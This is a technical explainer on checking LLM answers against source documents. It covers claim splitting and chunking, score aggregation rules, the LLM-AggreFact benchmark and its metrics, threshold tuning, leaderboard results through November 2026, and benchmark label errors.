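A user can test an explanation by changing the evidence it cites. Suppose a checker rejects the airline sentence and cites Trippler's remark "Weather, I understand". Without that remark, Trippler appears to say that both the weather and labour problems are within the airlines' control, so the checker should accept the sentence. If it still answers "unsupported", its verdict probably didn't depend on the remark.

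## Preparing claims and documents for checking

The answer to be checked is usually several paragraphs long, and its sources may run to thousands of words. Software therefore has to break the answer into claims, fit the documents into the checker's input and combine the scores into a verdict. Each step can introduce mistakes, and splitting claims into atomic facts, the most popular step, often improves accuracy only slightly.

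### From an answer to claims

The first step is to split the answer into sentences. A general model can judge all the sentences in one call if they share a document, as they do in a summary. *MiniCheck* tested this with GPT-4 on summaries of interviews and council meetings. Judging each summary in a single call cut the cost from $16.70 to $6.72. Balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 71.4 to 72.3 on the interviews and from 79.9 to 79.7 on the meetings. The saving comes from reading the document once per summary instead of once per sentence, so most of it disappears when each sentence has its own retrieved evidence. MiniCheck's own models can't judge several sentences in one call because they return one score per input.

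The next step is to decide which sentences contain something to check, since a sentence like "I hope this helps" needs no source. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, 277 of 311 sentences contained a factual statement. Those sentences yielded 678 smaller claims, of which 661 were factual and the rest were opinions or not really claims. On text like this, a filter can correctly skip at most 11% of sentences, and any factual sentence it drops by mistake goes unchecked. Filtering makes more sense for chatty answers full of advice.

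### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

Sentences such as "he was 25 years old" may also need decontextualisation. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite the claims in seven of its ten datasets, with the preceding sentences as context. This changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but average scores barely changed. GPT-4 stayed at 75.3, and the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck fell from 74.7 to 74.1. When Si and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 using GPT-4.1 for the rewriting, none of their ten models' scores changed by more than 0.3 points.

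Checkers can probably work without the rewriting because the document usually makes clear what the sentence refers to. If the page is about George Harrison, "he" is presumably Harrison. But this assumption is dangerous when a search returns the wrong page, because a checker could accept "he was 25 years old" based on an article about another musician.

Some changes on individual datasets were larger than the averages. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite, rewriting lowered the scores of all three original MiniCheck models, by as much as 6.1 points for the DeBERTa version, while GPT-4 lost only 0.1. On one set of answers to questions, GPT-4 gained 3.3 points. Rewriting adds details to a claim, and a strict checker may reject the claim because the document lacks one of them, such as a name.

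A system that retrieves evidence after the answer is written needs the full version of each claim, even if the checker doesn't, because a search for "he was 25 years old" won't find a page about Harrison's first solo album.

### Whether to split claims into facts

*MiniCheck* also tested decomposition. It split each claim into atomic facts, typically two to four, and accepted the claim only if every fact passed. This raised the number of checks, and their cost, by the same factor. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck lost 1.4, but the effect varied widely between datasets. On the news summaries with the longest claims, averaging 58 words, GPT-4 gained 3.4 points and Flan-T5 lost 4.0. In the 2025 tests by Si and colleagues, nine of the ten models gained between 0.1 and 0.5 points, and GPT-5.2 lost 0.2.

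Splitting a claim into separate facts can make a checker reject more true claims, because every fact has to pass. Suppose a true claim contains four facts and the checker passes a true fact 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the whole claim passes only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. To pass 90% of such claims, the checker would have to pass 97.4% of true facts.

Splitting does catch more errors. Suppose one of the four facts is false, and the checker flags 80% of false facts and passes 90% of true ones. The claim gets through only if the checker misses the false fact and passes the other three, which happens 0.2 × 0.9³ = 15% of the time. The checker therefore catches 85% of such claims, though some only because it wrongly flags a true fact. If it judged whole claims with the same 90% and 80% rates, its balanced accuracy would be 85%, compared with about 76% after splitting. In practice,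 a checker's mistakes on the same document tend to occur together, so the loss should be smaller than this. Still, splitting helps only if single facts are a good deal easier to judge than whole claims.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, put this trade-off into a formula. Splitting helps when

A(k_d) × (1 − E) > A(k_o) × (1 − e_r)

Here A is the checker's accuracy at a given level of complexity, k_o is the complexity of the original claim and k_d that of its parts. The term e_r is the error from one search for evidence, and E combines the errors from splitting with those from all the extra searches. A weak checker gains a lot from simpler claims, and a strong one has less to gain but suffers the same noise. The study doesn't measure the error terms, but it does compare three splitting methods across checkers and texts:

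| Text | Checker | Balanced accuracy, unsplit | Balanced accuracy, split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 to 56.9 |
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.0 | 71.1 to 76.8 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 56.8 | 56.3 to 59.0 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 to 67.3 |

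Every splitting method made MiniCheck worse on single sentences. On whole answers, MiniCheck's F1 rose from 48 to about 68, but its balanced accuracy rose by two points at most. Splitting apparently changed how many answers MiniCheck accepted far more than how well it distinguished good answers from bad. The pipeline also ran a new search for every fact, so some of the loss on WiCE may be due to worse evidence.

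A cleaner experiment used 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers. GPT-4o split each passage into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and fell steadily to 0.85 as the number of claims rose to nine. For nine-sentence passages, it was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six claims and 0.62 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no greater than the number of sentences. For most users, this means splitting an answer into sentences but no further.

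The best claim size also depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned T5 model was most confident on claims containing four facts, while a general Llama model with the same kind of evidence was most confident on single facts. They trained a small model to decide when to stop splitting, and rewarded it when the checker became more confident. On claims of two or four facts from Perplexity's answers, accuracy rose by 0.12 on average. But using confidence in place of correct labels is risky. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, the checker also became more confident, yet with retrieved evidence its accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the fixed splitting methods.

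### Matching each fact with its evidence

Splitting a claim may help more when each part comes with the right evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 399 complicated rumours from Twitter. Human annotators judged each part of a rumour and marked the news passages that settled it. A general-purpose model, Qwen3-14B, then decided whether the whole rumour was true.

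| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated | 0.434 |

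Splitting claims produced the gain of 0.06 only when the model had both hand-picked evidence and correct verdicts on the parts, which no real system has. With the model's own verdicts, about half of the gain remained. Without matched evidence, splitting did far worse than leaving the claim whole. On a larger fact-checking collection, where the model got the parts without verdicts and with all the evidence repeated, splitting lowered macro-F1 by 0.067.

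Akhter and colleagues also argue that a system should leave a doubtful part undecided, because a wrong verdict does more damage than no verdict. When a weaker model labeled 35% of the parts "unverified", the final score was 0.584, nearly as good as Qwen's 0.596. That fits the argument, but the weaker model's results varied too much between runs for the comparison to be conclusive.

The best reason to split a claim before searching is to find the right evidence. A sentence about a company's founding date and its latest profits may need two pages that no single query would return together. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, found that splitting helped most with claims that were partly right and partly wrong, and attributed this to better retrieval. *MiniCheck* likewise notes that a system may need to split claims to find evidence even if the checker can judge them without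 splitting.

The other good reason to split a sentence is to locate an error. If the airline sentence is only marked "unsupported", the reader has to go back through the whole transcript to find the problem, whereas four separate verdicts show that the weather claim failed. A user who only wants to locate errors can check whole sentences first and split only the ones that fail. This avoids most of the extra work and doesn't change the original verdicts.

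### What splitting can lose

In cases where the checker was right about the original text but wrong after it was split, Hu and colleagues found four kinds of splitting error: lost context, vague wording, needless fragments and changed meaning. FActScore's splitting method tends to produce too many fragments, while VeriScore's, which keeps only verifiable facts, tends to leave things out. From a passage about a Russian fighter jet, VeriScore's method dropped the sentence about what the jet's success would depend on. FActScore's produced "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which doesn't say what it is a factor in. When a model reviewed its own splits for such errors and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 with FActScore's method. With VeriScore's, it rose only from 67.3 to 68.3.

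Splitters can also invent content. *MixGR* (2024), a study of scientific search, gave a splitter a question about what bigger ocean waves cause "a greater extent of". The splitter answered it by stating that bigger waves cause more erosion, so a checker would be judging a claim that was not in the original text.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) describes a subtler problem, which is that splitters often repeat information across facts. For example, a splitter may produce "the album came out in 1968" and then "the album came out in 1968 in Britain". If the year is wrong, both facts fail, and the second seems to fail because of the country. This makes splitting much less useful for locating errors.

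Without the repetition, though, a bare fact may no longer mean what it meant in the sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by leaving the parts as they are and scoring the evidence for each one against the full original claim. A trained splitter can also split too little. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found statements with several parts that the splitter had left whole, and that then passed the check with evidence for only some of those parts.

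*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even a split that preserved truth could lose what the sentence implied. For example, splitting "The minister resigned after the report appeared" into "the minister resigned" and "the report appeared" loses the suggestion that the two events are connected.

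### Cutting up the document

Small checkers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long documents must also be split. The original MiniCheck models split them at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 400 to 500 tokens, score the claim against each chunk, and keep the highest score, as they do with separate documents. Documents in one of the benchmark's datasets average 1,841 words, or about four chunks.

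If the document is split between Lin's remark about the airlines and Trippler's reply, neither chunk contains enough to judge the claim about labour problems. Larger chunks reduce this risk, although models have trouble with evidence that is far apart even within one input. Smaller chunks make it easier to find a single relevant sentence, but checking more chunks, like checking more documents, raises the risk of a mistaken high score. If each irrelevant chunk has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken "supported", the chance that at least one does so is 8% for four independent chunks and 47% for 31.

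### Combining the scores

A single sentence may now have a dozen scores, one for each pairing of a fact with a chunk or document. The usual rules are that support from any one document is enough and that every fact must be supported, but the result can depend on which rule a system applies first. Suppose a sentence contains two facts. The first document gives them scores of 0.95 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.10 and 0.95. If one document has to support the whole sentence, the system takes the lower score within each document and then the higher of those two, which gives 0.10. If each fact can use a different document, the system takes the higher score for each fact and then the lower of those two, which gives 0.95.

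The second order handles evidence spread over several sources, but it works only if the facts can be separated. If one page describes a dentist called John Smith and another describes a marathon winner with the same name, the claim that John Smith, a dentist, won a marathon would pass even if they are different people.

Requiring every fact to hold also assumes that the checker rarely makes a mistake on a single fact. Hu and colleagues softened this requirement by using the harmonic mean of the scores. The table compares four rules on two examples. The first is the airline sentence, with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.08 and 0.90. The second is a true claim where the checker was unsure of one fact and gave it 0.40 instead of 0.08.

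| Rule | Airline sentence | True claim with one doubtful score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary average | 0.73 | 0.81 |

At a threshold of 0.5, only the harmonic mean gives the right result for both. It suits single sentences better than whole answers, because one low score matters less as the number of facts grows. A text with one fact at 0.08 and the rest at 0.95 passes once it has 13 facts.

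A stricter rule is to flag an entire answer if any one claim is contradicted. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) applies this rule in a system called HallDetect. A small language model extracts up to ten claims from an answer. The system splits the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, and an entailment model compares every claim with every chunk. A claim's score is its best support from any chunk minus its strongest contradiction from any chunk. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the answer. Otherwise, it flags the answer if the geometric mean of the claim scores is 0.5 or lower.

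In the paper's illustration, an article reports that a council approved a $4.2 million transit plan and that Mayor Ortiz praised it. The answer makes three claims:

- The council approved the plan. Support is 0.93 and contradiction 0.04, so the score is 0.89.
- Ortiz opposed the plan. Support is 0.18 and contradiction 0.86, so the score is −0.68.
- The new stations will have underground parking. Support is 0.06 and contradiction 0.21, so the score is −0.15.

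Either of the last two is enough to flag the answer. The article doesn't mention parking, so the third claim fails only because its low contradiction score happened to exceed its even lower support score. Had the contradiction score been 0.04, the claim would have scored 0.02, and the result would have depended on the geometric mean. In an answer with nine other claims at 0.89, the mean would be 0.61, and the answer would pass with the invented car park in it. The rule therefore catches contradictions but can miss additions, which are equally hallucinations under the strict definition.

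On one set of news summaries, HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the hallucinated ones, depending on the language model that extracted the claims. Of the summaries it flagged, 58% to 64% were hallucinated. The same entailment model, applied once to the whole document and summary, caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, but 83% of its flags were correct. A rival method that caught at least 98% was only five to seven points less precise than HallDetect, so HallDetect's high catch rate comes in large part from flagging nearly everything. On dialogue summaries, almost four in five of its flags were false alarms. Those rates might suit an auditor who reads every flagged text anyway, but they are poorly suited to a filter that blocks answers automatically.

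Oukelmoun and colleagues haven't compared HallDetect with MiniCheck. Their whole-document baseline splits neither the answer nor the document, so the gain could come from either step. They name pronouns as the system's main weakness. For example, a chunk that says "she voted against it" without naming the councillor can seem to contradict a true claim about the mayor, and under this rule one such mistake is enough to reject the whole answer.

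## Measuring a checker: LLM-AggreFact and its scores

Comparing two checkers fairly requires the same claims, labels and measure. Many developers get all three from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the *MiniCheck* researchers assembled in 2024 from ten existing datasets. They added an eleventh, RAGTruth, when they opened the benchmark's leaderboard. Human annotators labelled the claims. In all but one of the datasets, AI models wrote the claims without being instructed to make mistakes.

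### The eleven datasets

Four of the datasets contain summaries. AggreFact-CNN and AggreFact-XSum consist of news summaries by the best fine-tuned summarisers of their day. The CNN summaries are several sentences long, while the XSum ones are single sentences that paraphrase heavily. The two TofuEval sets contain summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and city council meetings (MeetingBank), written by six language models and labelled by linguists.

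ClaimVerify pairs sentences from four AI search engines with the pages they cited. LFQA contains answers to questions that ask for a simple explanation. The documents used to write those answers were chosen by people, retrieved by a model or picked at random. ExpertQA contains six systems' answers to questions from experts in 32 fields, and RAGTruth adds over 16,000 claims that models wrote from supplied passages.

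REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT use evidence that was found after the text was written. Each claim in REVEAL is a single step in a model's reasoning about a question, and annotators compared these steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia. FactCheck-GPT's claims are atomic facts, already rewritten to stand alone. WiCE is the dataset with human-written claims. It pairs Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite, and several earlier experiments used it.

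The table describes the test sets. The counts in the RAGTruth row come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a report on a checking system that its authors sell. The other rows come from *MiniCheck*.

| Dataset | Claims | Average document length (words) | Unsupported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 563 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 370 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 726 | 922 | 24% |
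| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 772 | 915 | 19% |
| WiCE | 358 | 1,683 | 69% |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | 103 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 1,841 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 100 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 506 | 20% |
| LFQA | 1,911 | 380 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | – | 8% |

The share of unsupported claims depends on how each dataset was built as well as on how often models make mistakes. FactCheck-GPT's annotators could label a retrieved page "irrelevant", and every claim paired with such a page counts as unsupported. Some of LFQA's answers came with randomly chosen documents. So a 76% share doesn't mean that three-quarters of what the model wrote was wrong.

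Five of the original datasets had labels for partial support, and *MiniCheck* maps them to "unsupported". This follows the rule that a document must support the whole claim, but it hides differences in severity, because a claim with one wrong detail out of four gets the same label as one that is entirely made up.

The researchers left out HaluEval and SummEdits, two well-known datasets in which a language model had followed instructions to insert errors into summaries, because they considered such errors unnatural. Bai and colleagues' checker led by 28 points on planted errors and by almost nothing on natural ones, which suggests that the choice was sensible. However, natural errors become dated. The claims in LLM-AggreFact come from models of early 2024 or before, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a checker will catch the mistakes of current models.

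### Balanced accuracy

LLM-AggreFact scores each dataset by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker passes, and FN is the number it wrongly flags. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it flags, and FP is the number it wrongly passes. The formula averages the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

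AggreFact-CNN, which has 501 supported claims and 57 unsupported ones, shows why ordinary accuracy is inadequate. The table compares four ways of judging these claims. The first two rows are hypothetical, and the last two are results from Hobbs and Hinson. Their system, GauntletScore, asks three commercial models questions about each claim and combines the answers by fixed rules. "Reader A" is one of those models used alone.

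| Checker | Unsupported caught (of 57) | Supported passed (of 501) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes everything | 0 | 501 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| Catches about half the errors | 28 | 451 | 85.8 | 69.6 | 66.7 |
| Reader A | 21 | 488 | 91.2 | 67.1 | 70.7 |
| GauntletScore | 33 | 476 | 91.2 | 76.5 | 76.2 |

A checker that passes everything catches no errors but scores almost 90% for accuracy, which is higher than the score of a checker that catches half the errors. Reader A and GauntletScore both judged 509 claims correctly, so their accuracy is the same. But GauntletScore caught 12 more errors and raised 12 more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy is nine points higher.

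The difference is so large because each caught error raises one of the two rates by 1/57, which adds 0.9 points to balanced accuracy once the rates are averaged. A false alarm subtracts only 0.1 points. This weighting suits a user for whom missed errors are much worse than false alarms, but someone who has to read every flagged sentence may prefer Reader A.

With so few unsupported claims, luck has a large effect on the score. The standard error of a rate p measured on n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 6.5 points for GauntletScore's catch rate of 57.9%, but only 1.0 point for the share of supported claims it passes. Because the score averages the two rates, its 95% margin is about 6.5 points either way, which agrees with the published interval of 69.8 to 83.0. A two-point lead on AggreFact-CNN is therefore very weak evidence that one checker is better, since it can come from catching two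 or three more errors.

### Why macro-F1 gives a different number

Several of the studies described earlier report macro-F1 instead, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. With only two verdicts, each F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (2c + e)

where c is the number of claims that correctly received that verdict and e is the total number of mistakes. Reader A made 49 mistakes. Its F1 is 976 / 1,025, or 95.2%, for "supported" and 42 / 91, or 46.2%, for "unsupported", which gives a macro-F1 of 70.7.

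The two measures can rank checkers differently. In the table, the checker that catches about half the errors scores higher than Reader A on balanced accuracy and lower on macro-F1. It catches seven more errors than Reader A but raises 37 more false alarms. Those false alarms are a small share of the 501 supported claims, so they hardly lower balanced accuracy, but they make the checker's flags much less precise.

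Macro-F1 also depends on the proportion of claims that are supported. If AggreFact-CNN had equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, Reader A with the same two rates would still have a balanced accuracy of 67.1, but its macro-F1 would fall from 70.7 to 63.8.

For these reasons, a macro-F1 from one paper can't be compared with a balanced accuracy from another. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact, and Si and colleagues give it a macro-F1 of 80.7 on those datasets and Hover, but the higher number is not evidence of a better result. Metric names can also be misleading. Lin and colleagues report a "macro-averaged F1" for CPIL, but they calculate one F1 score per dataset and average over the 11 datasets rather than over the two verdicts.

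### One average for eleven datasets

The headline score is the plain average of the 11 balanced accuracies. RAGTruth contains 56% of the claims but accounts for only an eleventh of the score. As a result, catching one more error in AggreFact-CNN raises the average 22 times as much as catching one more in RAGTruth.

Pooling all the claims and calculating a single balanced accuracy would avoid this imbalance but create a worse problem. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested Jev, the general model that answers questions with probabilities, on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, the part meant for tuning, with 45 claims from each dataset. Jev scored 79.3 when the claims were pooled and 73.3 when the datasets' scores were averaged.

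The pooled score is higher because the dataset a claim comes from is a strong clue to its label. A system that could recognise only the source dataset could pass every claim from the six datasets where most claims in the sample are supported, and reject every claim from the other five. It would then pass 230 of the 297 supported claims and catch 158 of the 198 unsupported ones, for a pooled balanced accuracy of 78.6. That is almost as good as Jev, even though the system would not read any documents. Its balanced accuracy on each separate dataset would be 50.

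Averaging the datasets removes this shortcut, but the average is still noisy. Hobbs and Hinson report an average of 79.5 for GauntletScore on the full test set, with a 95% interval from 78.5 to 80.5. Small samples are much noisier. Do Rosario and Atef's sample contains only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, so the verdict on one of them moves the overall average by 1.1 points. Their interval for Jev runs from 68.5 to 77.9. The same version of Jev averages 78.7 on the leaderboard, above that interval, though the two tests used different claims and may have used different questions.

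Researchers can detect smaller differences between two systems if they have both systems' verdicts on every claim. GauntletScore leads Reader A by an average of 1.7 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.5, so the lead is probably real. The leaderboard doesn't publish intervals or tests of this kind, and its top five systems are within one point of each other.

Even checkers that truly tie on average score can differ in practice. GPT-6 Astra, a general OpenAI model that do Rosario and Atef also ran on their 495 claims, averaged 73.8, half a point more than Jev. But Jev passed 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone choosing a filter needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, but most published tables give only the average.

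### Fixed and tuned thresholds

A checker's result also depends on its threshold. *MiniCheck* sets each threshold at the midpoint of the checker's score range, which is 0.5 for most checkers and 2.5 for QAFactEval, whose scores run from 0 to 5. Many earlier studies instead chose the threshold that worked best on each dataset's development set, then measured accuracy on the test set.

The table gives the 2024 results on the original ten datasets, with both kinds of threshold where they are available.

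| Model | Fixed threshold | Tuned for each dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | – |
| MiniCheck (770 million parameters) | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | – |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | – |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| T5 entailment model (11 billion parameters) | 61.0 | 62.9 |

SummaC-CV is a version of SummaC that uses a small trained layer to combine its comparisons between the claim and the parts of the document. With tuned thresholds it is close to AlignScore, but with a fixed threshold it loses 9.2 points and falls behind GPT-3.5, while MiniCheck loses only 0.4 points. On FactCheck-GPT alone, SummaC-CV drops from 74.3 to 53.4. Its scores must separate supported from unsupported claims fairly well, but the best threshold is far from 0.5 and differs between datasets.

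A fixed threshold is the better test for users who have a new kind of document and no labels, while tuned thresholds are a better test for those who can label some examples. The LLM-AggreFact maintainers recommend trying tuning in practice, although they note that the strongest general models gain little from it. Tuning can also lower scores when the development set isn't representative. It reduced MiniCheck's score on ClaimVerify from 74.6 to 73.8.

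Choosing a threshold on the same claims being scored is a more serious problem, because it fits the threshold to those claims' quirks. Do Rosario and Atef measured the effect with a system that accepts Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6 Astra. The system's balanced accuracy was 75.8 when they chose the cut-off for "confident" on the claims being scored, and 74.1 when they chose it on other claims. The 1.7-point difference would have been enough to reorder most of the leading systems.

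### Standings since 2024

In 2024 the small MiniCheck matched the best general models, and the 7-billion-parameter version from Bespoke Labs then took first place on the leaderboard. In 2025 Bergeron and colleagues listed the main results, taking most of them from the leaderboard but running Qwen3-32B themselves with their own prompt. Hobbs and Hinson copied the most recent results from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and checked them again on 15 November.

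| System | Parameters | Average over 11 datasets | Reported in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not public | 77.2 | 2025 |
| MiniCheck (Bespoke Labs) | 7 billion | 77.4 | 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 77.6 | 2025 |
| nimble-v4 (Bespoke Labs) | 9 billion | 77.8 | November 2026 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | Not given | 78.5 | November 2026 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe AI) | Not given | 78.7 | November 2026 |
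| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 27 billion | 78.7 | November 2026 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27 billion | 79.0 | November 2026 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 27 billion | 79.5 | November 2026 |
| GauntletScore | Three models | 79.5 | November 2026 |

GauntletScore's developers reported its figure themselves, and it wasn't among the leaderboard's published entries. All the other systems from November 2026 are general models like Jev, which their makers call decision models. So general models now hold the top places, and the company behind the best-known 7-billion-parameter checker has two of them. But the 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 is only 0.4 points ahead of a narrow checker of similar size that is two years older.

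Scores have risen slowly. The 2024 and 2026 averages aren't directly comparable, because only the 2026 average includes RAGTruth, one of the easier datasets, which raises the average of every strong system. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.3, three points more than GPT-4 in 2024. Most of that gain comes from ClaimVerify (up 8.3 points), WiCE (6.7) and LFQA (5.9). Scores on the other seven rose by 2.5 points or less.

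Single models have made no clear progress on AggreFact-CNN. The small MiniCheck scored 69.9 in 2024, and the six decision models score between 63.9 and 67.8. GauntletScore's 76.5 is the best result so far, and Hobbs and Hinson attribute part of its lead over Reader A to judging these long summaries one sentence at a time. Scores on ExpertQA have hardly changed either. GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the leading systems now score 59 to 61. Wrong labels may be part of the reason such different models level off at similar scores, and Seo and colleagues built a cleaned-up test set, ClearFacts, to address them.

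### Training on the benchmark

The leaderboard is meant for systems that weren't trained on the benchmark's examples, but anyone can download its development set of about 30,400 labelled claims. ThinknCheck was trained on 24,100 of these, while the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which it narrowly beat, used none. Rao and colleagues also report a score of 79.2 for ThinknCheck-Science, the version trained with extra scientific and arithmetic examples. That score would put it among the top three in November 2026.

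This is legitimate because the test claims were not in the training data. *MiniCheck* split four of the datasets at random, but kept all the answers to any one question on the same side of the split. Still, ThinknCheck could learn how each group of annotators treats partial support or a loose paraphrase, and what kinds of mistake each dataset contains. To find out whether ThinknCheck is the better checker, someone would have to train MiniCheck on the same 24,100 examples.

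Tests on other data avoid some of this problem. On SciFact, which neither model had trained on, ThinknCheck scored 64.7 and MiniCheck 50.0. This favours ThinknCheck, though MiniCheck's score of exactly 50.0 may reflect a poor threshold or a fault in the set-up. ThinknCheck-Science scored 66.4, but that result is less informative because its training included 614 SciFact examples.

Other recent systems made less use of the labels, or none. Hobbs and Hinson trained no model, but they chose GauntletScore's rules and thresholds on the development set. The system scored 80.1 on the claims used to choose them, 79.3 on fresh development claims and 79.5 on the test set, so fitting the rules to particular claims raised the score by less than a point. CPIL apparently used no benchmark labels. Lin and colleagues took its examples from the 16,700 released with *FactCG*, and *FactCG*'s own synthetic examples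 also total 16,700. Hobbs and Hinson list sizes and scores for the decision models at the top of the table but not their training data, so it is unclear how these models' results compare with those of systems that never used the development labels.

The test labels are also public, so a general model's web training data may include them. Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge they can't rule this out for the models in their own system. The risk grows with time, which makes it harder to tell how much of the three-point rise since 2024 is due to better checking.

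MiniCheck has a slight connection to the benchmark. The 400 Wikipedia sentences behind its claim-to-document examples came from earlier collections, including WiCE. GPT-4 wrote new documents for them, so no WiCE labels were used. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped, since the score on WiCE rose from 72.2 to 75.5 when the *MiniCheck* researchers removed the claim-to-document examples.

### What other benchmarks add

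*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that most claims in LLM-AggreFact only require a checker to find the relevant passage and match it with the claim. Few require it to combine several sentences or work through a series of steps. A high score is therefore good evidence that a checker can find and match text, but weak evidence that it can reason. Lei and colleagues counted hops and got a less extreme result, with only about half of real sentences needing a single link. The two findings can both be true, because one sentence in a document may state several links.

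A checker with a high average on LLM-AggreFact can still be poor at checking arithmetic. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averages 77.4 on the benchmark, but it correctly judged only 51.3% of the claims that Rao and colleagues made from school maths problems. Half of those claims were wrong, so guessing would score about 50%.

*MiniCheck* also acknowledges that none of its datasets requires a checker to combine evidence from separate documents or from distant parts of one document. The researchers had no human-labelled dataset of model output in languages other than English, so they could not test how well their checkers work in those languages.

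Three other benchmarks cover some of what is missing, although none of them tests other languages. They include Hover and CoverBench, where the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell well behind o1:

- Hover contains claims that depend on facts from as many as four Wikipedia articles. A checker that scores each article separately will tend to reject true claims.
- CoverBench tests complex claims against long or structured sources, including financial tables. A checker may have to find the right cells and calculate with them.
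- HaluBench, which the company Patronus AI released with its Lynx checker in 2024, consists of questions, documents and answers, some of them from finance and medicine. It tests specialist text, but many of its examples come from HaluEval, so it has the planted errors that LLM-AggreFact was designed to avoid.

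## Label errors and the comparison with frontier models

A benchmark score measures how often a checker agrees with human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels are wrong at random, a checker whose true accuracy is a will score

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 7% of labels wrong, a perfect checker scores 93%. A checker that is right 90% of the time scores 84.4%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 75.8%, so a real gap of 10 points is measured as 8.6. Random errors only narrow the gaps between scores, but errors that follow a pattern can change the ranking, for instance if the annotators were stricter about paraphrases than some of the checkers are.

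### Finding the wrong labels

Seo and colleagues tried to find out how many labels are wrong without rereading everything. They drew 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks: the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, plus Hover, CoverBench and SciFact. Most datasets contributed about 100 claims, and Hover and CoverBench contributed nearly 300 each. About half of the claims carried the label "supported". The search had three stages:

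1. Four general models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged every claim and wrote out their reasoning. For about 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o-mini then judged that reasoning three times, with a different question each time: whether it covered every part of the claim, whether it led to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. A disagreement went forward only if it passed all three tests. This left 344 claims, a fifth of the sample.
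3. Five of the researchers reviewed these claims, with two people reading each one. Both readers decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both readers found nothing debatable, the original label was wrong when both judged the reasoning correct, and the model was wrong when both judged it incorrect. Every other case counted as ambiguous.

The readers found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous claims and 68 model errors. When a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed the screening, the model was clearly wrong only one time in five. The wrong labels and ambiguous claims together make up 16% of the sample.

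In the first round, the two readers agreed on only 52% of the claims. They then rechecked 171 disagreements that might have come from carelessness and revised some of their answers. Each claim took about four minutes. If that is the time per reader, the 344 claims took a combined 46 hours or so, and the full sample would have taken over 230.

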